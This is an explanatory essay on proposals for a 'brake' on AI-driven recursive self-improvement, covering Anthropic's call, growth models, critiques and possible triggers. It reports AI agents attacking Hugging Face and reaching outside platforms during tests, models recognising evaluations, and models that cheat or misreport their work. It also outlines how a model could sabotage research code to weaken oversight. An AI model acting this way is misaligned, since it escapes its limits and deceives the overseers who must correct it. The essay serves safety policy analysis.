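# A brake pedal for self-improving AI: what it would take to slow AI development when AI helps build its successors

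## What a brake on self-improving AI means and where the idea came from

A brake on self-improving AI is a mechanism that developers or governments prepare in advance so they can slow or stop the use of AI to build more capable AI once a stated condition is met. The image comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 4 June 2026 he told Anderson Cooper of CNN that when he looked down at the car the industry was driving, "all I have is a gas pedal. I don't have a brake pedal." Isidore also reports, in *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*, that Clark wanted the pedal because AI companies may soon run "fleets of scientists", much larger and faster than any before, and that he asked how people would keep control of them.

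He worries about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors and each generation does that work better than the last. In its "full" form, no human takes part. Nobody had reached the full form by the end of November 2026, but AI models were already doing a good deal of the work on their successors. A brake meant to prevent the full form has to act on this partial one.

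### The option to slow down

Clark gave the interview on the day that he and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's Anthropic Institute, published *When AI builds itself*, the essay behind the image. The essay describes how Anthropic is delegating more and more of AI development to its own models; Claude wrote over four-fifths of the code that the company merged in May 2026. It outlines three possible futures. The trend may stall for lack of a new idea or of chips and electricity. AI may take over most of the work while people continue to choose research directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this second future. Or the models may build their successors alone. In that case, the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control.

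They conclude that slowing down would probably be good if it worked, because it would give society's institutions and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend) time to catch up. But if only careful developers slow down, the least cautious ones catch up with them and everyone may be less safe. So they ask for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", where "frontier" means at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

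Favaro and Clark did not ask anyone to stop AI development in June 2026, but newsrooms tended to leave out that they wanted only the option to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described Anthropic as urging a global pause. The headline of 6abc's version of the CNN story, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, described a call for a "global freeze". Anthropic continued development, completing training runs for three more models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

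Anthropic's terms for a credible pause require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. The parties must also specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who decides whether either condition has been met. Favaro and Clark expect verification to be hard because a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, the necessary inputs have many other uses, and whoever continues in secret may inherit the lead. Even detection, which only requires noticing that a party may be cheating, is harder than with other technologies. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can build a verification regime, but concede that such regimes took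 decades. One company could pause alone immediately, but they think this would mostly change who is in the lead.

All of these parts of a brake were missing in June 2026. Favaro and Clark proposed no capability threshold, no duration and no adjudicating body. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, called the company short on specifics and got no reply when he asked how the brake would work. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told him that he did not believe the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, since Elon Musk would never agree to one. There is some basis for suspecting Anthropic's motives, because it had filed for a stock-market listing only days before and a general pause would preserve its lead. But a self-interested company can still propose a mechanism that works, so the claim about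 rivals is the more serious objection. The Indian Express reported that Musk's company SpaceXAI was among those that backed Anthropic's call for a slowdown in the autumn. This is some evidence against Giansiracusa's claim, though a statement of support is easy for a company to make.

### How developers build a frontier model, and which parts AI now does

Work on a new model starts with research on small ones, where staff can try ideas cheaply. In pretraining, the next stage, the developer feeds a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, which number in the billions or more, until it predicts well what comes next in the data. This occupies a large cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training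 process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can also learn to score well without doing the task. Testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company then has its own staff use the model, which the industry calls internal deployment, and may later release it to customers. The stages overlap a good deal, and testing goes on throughout.

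AI has entered this sequence unevenly, and its role is easiest to see in small-scale research. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, spent months cutting the training time of Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, to just over two hours. In March 2026 he handed the job to an AI agent called Autoresearch, which cut the time to one hour and 48 minutes in two days and to one hour and 39 minutes after five more. Among other changes, the agent picked better starting values and widened the span of text that the model attends to. Karpathy did not think any of the changes were novel, but he had missed them. Nanochat is much smaller than a frontier model, and the gains on record at production scale are more modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found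 a faster way to multiply matrices, which sped up the training of the company's Gemini model by 1%.

AI also helps keep large training runs going. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to a single obscure debugging setting. For some years, developers have let models grade other models' answers in reinforcement learning. Claude wrote much of Anthropic's code, and it also reviews proposed changes to that code before they are merged.

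The same company has also given a group of Claude agents an entire research project, on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Its researchers scored the agents' method by how much of the performance gap between the two models it recovered. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the project is better evidence of how well agents pursue a goal than of how well they choose one. The method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

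Internal deployment deserves particular attention because a model can start helping to build its successor as soon as staff can use it, even if no customer ever has. It can write the code, run the small experiments and monitor the pretraining run.

### AI-assisted development and full recursive self-improvement

Full RSI would require every task in AI development to run without people, and coding is only one of those tasks. Hindustan Times lists theorists, programmers, systems engineers who take a design from toy to production scale, people who look for new training data, and safety teams. Programmers may soon do their job without writing a line of code, but it may be some time before an AI system can negotiate the purchase of a collection of undigitised scientific papers. As of mid-2026, large models could build small models on their own and other large models with human help, but none could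 build its own successor.

People in the field use the term for both things, so their statements can seem to contradict each other. Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its successor autonomously, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI was starting to happen across the industry, but he was referring to AI's growing part in building the next generation, with people still in charge. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's research that autumn and found this partial kind, with human researchers in control and using the models largely as research assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic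 co-founder, summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Clark estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement.

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research problems well, because each researcher would direct far more work than before. If that is right, much of the acceleration would already have happened by the time a brake engaged, if it were set to wait until no humans were involved in the research.

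### What a brake is not

A brake would leave existing models running. Clark described such a pause to the BBC two weeks after the CNN interview. In The Interview podcast's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he imagined a world that takes all the benefits it can in biology and medical research while taking "a pause on AI research". A hospital that uses Claude would notice the pause only later, when no better model arrived. A brake would restrict the use of models, including existing ones, for capability research, which is work meant to make future models more capable, as opposed to safety or security work.

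Delaying a product release does little to slow the loop, though it can look like braking from outside the company. According to The Indian Express, the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came from unreleased models. A delay might even help research. Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in Hindustan Times that companies must divide scarce computing capacity among paying customers, training and research, and a model that no customer can use leaves more for training and research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* lists three things that Anthropic held back in 2026: the pretraining of its next model, the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and the general release of new frontier models. The first two delays affect how fast successors arrive, while the third mainly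 affects customers and people who might misuse the product.

A brake also differs from a permanent ban because it has a release condition, which developers must show they have met before they speed up again. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban. Their bill, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. He prefers "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capability enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is far too weak. He compares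 the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who will not be safe at 50 and has to stop the car. His objection is to braking too lightly, and a brake can also bring the car to a complete stop and let it start again once the fog has lifted.

A brake also differs from the emergency shutdown of a single system. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test that had nothing to do with that platform. Shutting down such agents leaves in place the training process that produced them, and the next model may behave the same way with greater ability. A brake acts on the training process and can be used without an accident. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

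### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is much older than the technology. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument starts from a machine that already outdoes people at everything. The concern in 2026 starts earlier, with machines that do some of the work of AI development well and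 some of it badly, which makes it harder to say when to act.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. No leading developer stopped. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His point about alignment research is fair, but it is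 less fair to the letter, because the signatories also wanted the time for shared safety protocols and regulation, neither of which had to wait for better models.

Companies took up a different idea that year, the "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, specified protections will be in place before it goes further. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and other leading developers followed, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. Unlike the pause letter, these frameworks tied the trigger to test results instead of the calendar. But they were voluntary, and the companies could rewrite them. Anthropic had at first promised that by the time it reached its third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth and the tests that would warn when it was needed.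 In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publishing those tests, and a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated".

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what one thinks the frameworks were for. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to an early product release, vague and thinly justified at first and meant to be revised constantly, because mature standards could take decades. This is a reasonable case for trying things out. But rivals deciding whether to slow down together need to know that the condition they agreed on will still apply months later, and they can't get that assurance from a text its author may revise at will.

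### From image to proposals, June to November 2026

Also in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likened political institutions faced with AI to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. The Hugging Face attack followed in July, and Amodei later gave it and RSI itself as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. On 12 September he published a three-step plan. The first step is embedded evaluators, outside examiners with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. At the end of September President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to the first in his plan. In October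 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's separate report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out on 5 November. On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. One was a speed limit on RSI, which would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may work on its successors. He committed Anthropic to a 14-day wait in the meantime.

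## How the feedback loop could speed up, and whether it needs a brake

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is worth having only if the feedback loop can speed up. I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would once machines could design better machines. Economists who have since modelled the loop are less sure, because each better generation of AI adds research labour, but each further improvement also takes more labour to find. Progress speeds up or dwindles depending on whether the supply of research labour grows faster than the amount each improvement requires.

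### The loop as a growth model

Economists summarise the race with one number, the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability is what a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips by improving its algorithms, data and code. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far by people or machines. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as capable.

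Suppose AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much work as the previous one. The workforce has only doubled, so the work takes 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down even though machines do everything. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the previous one but only 0.89 times as long. With r at 2, it takes 1.41 times as much work and 0.71 times as long. If r is exactly 1, the pace never changes.

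These ratios compound. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the recent pace of software progress at one doubling every 4.5 months or so, and the table starts each case from there. (Their paper has 22 authors, including Jack Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.)

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
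|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 months | 14.8 months | 65 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.5 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.5 months | 1.1 months | 6 days |

For any r above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the model predicts infinite capability after about 41 months for an r of 1.2 and 15 months for an r of 2. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats such a result as a sign that something outside the model must take over earlier. One candidate is the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, capability may still grow faster than exponentially,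 but it remains finite at any given time. Large training runs can take three months or more, and a compulsory wait between generations would raise the minimum.

### What the estimates of r rest on

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9, all on the accelerating side. But their 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2. In two of the three subfields, the data are therefore compatible with a loop that fizzles out.

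The inputs are also rough. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of different people who published papers in a subfield, and existing estimates of r measure output by how much less computing power a model needs in training. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some ideas bring large gains only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. An estimate that credits all of the gain to research is therefore too high for a world where the stock of chips stays fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which lowers the estimated r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but it adds little independent support because Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson,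 who wrote it, are both among the 22.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that, after full automation and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The simple formula above assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery, whereas their calculation uses the historical averages, which imply a factor of about 2.6. That is odd because, as the paper notes, researchers who work at the same time tend to duplicate one another's efforts. If doubling the workforce only doubles the pace and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. This assumption therefore changes the date by half a year, but whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r.

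### What could hold the loop back

r already accounts for some of the friction. In chips, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, and AI agents seem to have the same problem on small tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made 82 improvements for a combined 33-fold speed-up, with each further 1% taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, because people keep observing that they take only the low-hanging fruit. Karpathy's agent also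 fits this pattern, as it saved about as much time in its first two days as in the next five.

Scarce computing power for experiments is a separate constraint. A million AI researchers would have to test their ideas on the same chips. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. In that case better algorithms would not help, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and for the final run in the same proportion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small tests may mislead researchers about what works at scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and they may get better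 at it.

Another constraint, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI did 80% of the work of building a model instantly and the other 20% took as long as ever, the whole job would go five times faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress jumps when AI improves one component of training, then stalls on a component it can't improve. Some components also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. But Amdahl's limit rises as AI automates more of the work. At 95% the maximum speedup is twentyfold, so how long a spurt lasts depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining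 tasks.

Human review is one of those tasks, and AI systems still need it because they sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work. Unlike the other constraints, human review can be dropped whenever a company likes. A developer that lets its models approve their own experiments immediately gains speed but loses the people most likely to notice that something has gone wrong. Human review can't be relied on to restrain the loop, because competition gives every company a reason to cut it.

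Data may also run short outside the tasks that a computer can check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that developers get round the shortage in mathematics and coding by having a model generate many problems and answers, then training on the ones that check out. This works much less well in biology, where a check may need a laboratory and several weeks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AI improving rapidly at software and mathematics while much of the economy changes little. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also rejects the inference that general superintelligence follows shortly after AI research is fully automated. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because breaking into computer systems is also software work.

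### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The most careful attempt to measure the loop so far is a paper by nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The loop's strength is the product of three links, and acceleration is self-sustaining if that product exceeds 1. The first link is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year in the data they use. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. They find that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity, which must be at least 15% for the product to exceed 1.

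Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on that last link, so they make a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported working four times as fast with a recent model. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but even 9% falls short of the 15% needed. They conclude that the loop did not sustain itself over this period but appears to be getting stronger.

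The gap between 9% and 15% is not a safe margin. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, instead of 1, the threshold would drop to about 8% and the loop would already have crossed it. This comparison is loose because the two measures count research inputs differently, but it shows roughly how much depends on one assumed number. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than they used to, each unit of input may be producing less progress. In a piece for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

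In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is more confident that the loop is weak. He thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and this task length was similar in July to its average over the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but a gap this wide is good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks.

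Naam's figures are weaker evidence about the loop. They measure what models do without help, whereas the loop needs only that people and models together work faster. Researchers may also give harder jobs to better models, which would keep the success rate flat while the models improved. Naam notes that AI completes none of Anthropic's research tasks entirely alone. Chan and colleagues cite the same company's report that the share Claude completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Both are correct, but the second matters more for deciding whether to prepare a brake, because it shows the trend.

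Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, calls the middle position "lossy self-improvement". In this view, models do help to build their successors, but each pass round the loop loses some of the gain to friction, so progress continues without exploding. In the earlier essay *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert grants that extrapolating from conditions inside the labs leads naturally to an explosion. He adds that forecasts of one assume strong coding agents will mature into research agents with a better grasp of experiments. His argument is plausible, but losses alone don't rule out an explosion, because a loop can lose a good deal at every link and still have a product above 1.

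The same caution applies to an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* They find that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, with each unit of progress taking more effort than the last. Ho and Whitfill's numbers also imply this, yet their central values of r are still above 1. Whether the feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the automated workforce grows. Smith also gives the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models have abruptly improved, because persistence helps in both.

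Chan and colleagues are more worried than Naam or Lambert, but they agree, citing Cunningham's paper, that the loop has not crossed the threshold. They think newer systems are probably approaching it. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this does not settle the question either, because a one-time speedup and the start of a compounding acceleration look the same at first.

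### Why prepare before the loop is proven

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and when it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. AI development can pass this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid below it. The pace of progress is therefore an unreliable sign of whether development has passed the threshold, which is the best argument for building the brake early.

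In the simple model, the acceleration would be hard to see at first. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, software doubles three times in the first year, an eightfold gain. At a constant pace it would double about 2.7 times, a sixfold gain. The published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress collected by Cunningham and colleagues already vary by more than that, from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold. An observer could not tell the two cases apart for a year or more, and by then each doubling would take only about three months. If r were 2, the acceleration would be obvious sooner, but there would be far less time left to respond.

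Preparations also take time. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to check that companies comply with an agreement, and ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. Officials cannot improvise either in the five weeks that a year's progress might then take. In August 2025, METR asked experts and elite forecasters about the chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. Even an 8% chance justifies preparing for something that could make people lose control of their most capable machines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), adds that a plan should also hold up if 2027 passes and self-improvement has not taken off. A brake that nobody has to use meets this test better than a permanent slowdown, which imposes the same burden whether or not the danger is real.

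Preparing a brake has its own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except one it favours, and delay also postpones any medicines AI would have helped to find. These risks are stronger reasons to take care over who controls the brake and when they may use it than to go without one.

### Whether a brake aims at the wrong thing

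Some critics accept all the arithmetic but still think self-improvement is the wrong target. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In weak recursion, a technology helps to make more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the rails for further railways. This is common in the history of technology. Strong recursion is the same as full RSI and has never happened. Ball supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but he sees only weak recursion in 2026 and opposes banning it. A ban would also damage safety work, because AI companies rely on AI to monitor their agents, secure their systems and do alignment research.

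Ball is right about the drawbacks of a ban, but a brake doesn't have to be a ban. His distinction is also a poor guide to when the loop becomes dangerous, because it depends on who does the work, while acceleration depends on how strong the feedback is. Feedback could become self-sustaining while people still choose the goals, and a fully automated loop could die out if r is below 1. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball expected the effective workforces of the leading labs to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them machines. A few thousand people can remain formally in charge of such a workforce without being able to follow what it does. People could therefore also lose the practical control that Ball wants to protect while the recursion is still weak by his definition.

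Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. He attributes much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, which include coding but not choosing what to research. He argues that a closed loop of copies of one model lacks variety and may end up like a microphone held to its own loudspeaker. He cites an experiment that gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents managed the engineering but failed at the rest. They did not take feedback well or start again when an approach had plainly failed.

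This is good evidence against full RSI in 2026. It is weaker evidence about a loop that includes people, because researchers can supply the variety and judgment that the models lack, while the models run far more experiments than the researchers could alone. We also can't tell from the experiment how long the weakness will last. If it persists, the brake stays off and little will have been lost by preparing it. If a new training method removes it, the last large obstacle to full automation may disappear within one generation of models, and a government that only then began work on a brake would be too late.

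The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories and institutions had to reorganise around it. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people adopt it, and they argue that society should invest in resilience instead of trying to control the technology at its source. Some evidence supports them on adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in three years.

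But internal deployment skips most of this delay, because a developer doesn't have to persuade customers before its new model starts on research. Harm can also start during internal deployment, as it did when agents running in an internal test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. If institutions adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they will need more time when capabilities arrive quickly, and a brake is one of the few ways to give it to them.

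In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith doubts that the debate about an explosion matters much in practice, because AI is improving so fast that it will probably be strongly superhuman in most respects soon, even without an explosion. If he is right, a brake that responds only to acceleration would stay off while steady progress produced the same dangerous systems a few years later.

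## Choosing what would trigger the brake

Acceleration alone is too narrow a trigger if steady progress can produce the same dangerous systems as an intelligence explosion. The table compares six conditions that could activate a brake.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How early it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a capability test | A model able to do research work, even if nobody uses it yet | Speed-ups from many people using a merely helpful model; models that recognise the test | Early, if testing comes before internal deployment |
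| Progress speeds up by a set factor | Acceleration from any use of AI, including simple assistance | Steady progress towards a dangerous system | Late, because benchmark scores reflect research done months before |
| AI leads a set share of research | The handover of work from people to models | Speed-ups in work that people still lead | Before full automation, if the share is low enough |
| People can no longer review the work effectively | Research that nobody understands or can correct | Rapid progress that people can still follow | Early only if the developer regularly tests its reviewers |
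| A serious incident | Failures that no test anticipated | Sabotage or errors that nobody notices | After the harm or the near miss |
| Capability outruns safety | Dangerous capability reached at any speed | Flaws that the safety tests can't detect | Before training or release, if somebody has set the levels in advance |

### How the triggers would have performed in 2026

OpenAI relies mainly on capability tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the safety document that the company published with those two models in November 2026. To judge whether a model can help improve AI, OpenAI gives it the code and logs of failed research experiments and asks what went wrong. It also asks the model to write faster code for an OpenAI chip, cut the training time of a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and build models for machine-learning competitions.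 Staff can run all these tests before they put the model to work.

But scores can jump, so a developer that waits for a middling score may never see one. Mowshowitz calls Astra's gain on the small-model task huge and thinks it shows how fast AI goes from being little help to being a lot of help. Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, so a low score is weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but it conceded on its policy page that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

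The share of research led by AI is easier to track over time. At Anthropic it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. On that projection, a trigger set at AI leading half of all research might leave about six months before near-full automation. It also would not have activated during the doubling of progress that METR found in 2026, because people still led most of the work.

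A speed-up trigger would have caught that doubling, but it can also fire for the wrong reason. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Mowshowitz thinks some of its apparent acceleration may come from catching up. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball raises the doubt that although METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, companies have also bought an enormous amount of computing power to run their models, and much AI research now happens on it. But a company that pays for chips to run research agents is buying AI research labour, the input that drives the feedback loop, so this doubt is weaker than it seems. Still, spending cannot grow at that rate for ever, so the acceleration may fade without any brake.

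A trigger based on human review would come closest to protecting the practical control that Ball wants people to keep. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. OpenAI describes how a model could alter test results or plant weaknesses in research software through changes that look like ordinary work. If those changes got past human and automated checks, they would weaken the safeguards on later models. No developer has published a threshold for failed review. One way to set it would be to plant known faults in AI-written code, count how many the reviewers find, and engage the brake when the number falls below an agreed level. The faults would have to be subtle, since reviewers who catch crude ones may still miss sabotage.

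Serious incidents have so far been the most effective trigger. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems after its models reached outside platforms during testing, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Companies respond to incidents more readily than to disputed estimates because incidents are harder to deny. But incidents are a poor guide to the feedback loop, because an agent can break out of a test while progress is slow, and the loop can accelerate for months without an accident. A brake that engages only after serious incidents also gives developers a reason to classify incidents as minor.

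### The thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic calls the relevant threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Zinner explains that faster improvement across the company's models can also meet it. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace, so that one year brings the progress "one would see in two years at baseline". The baseline includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

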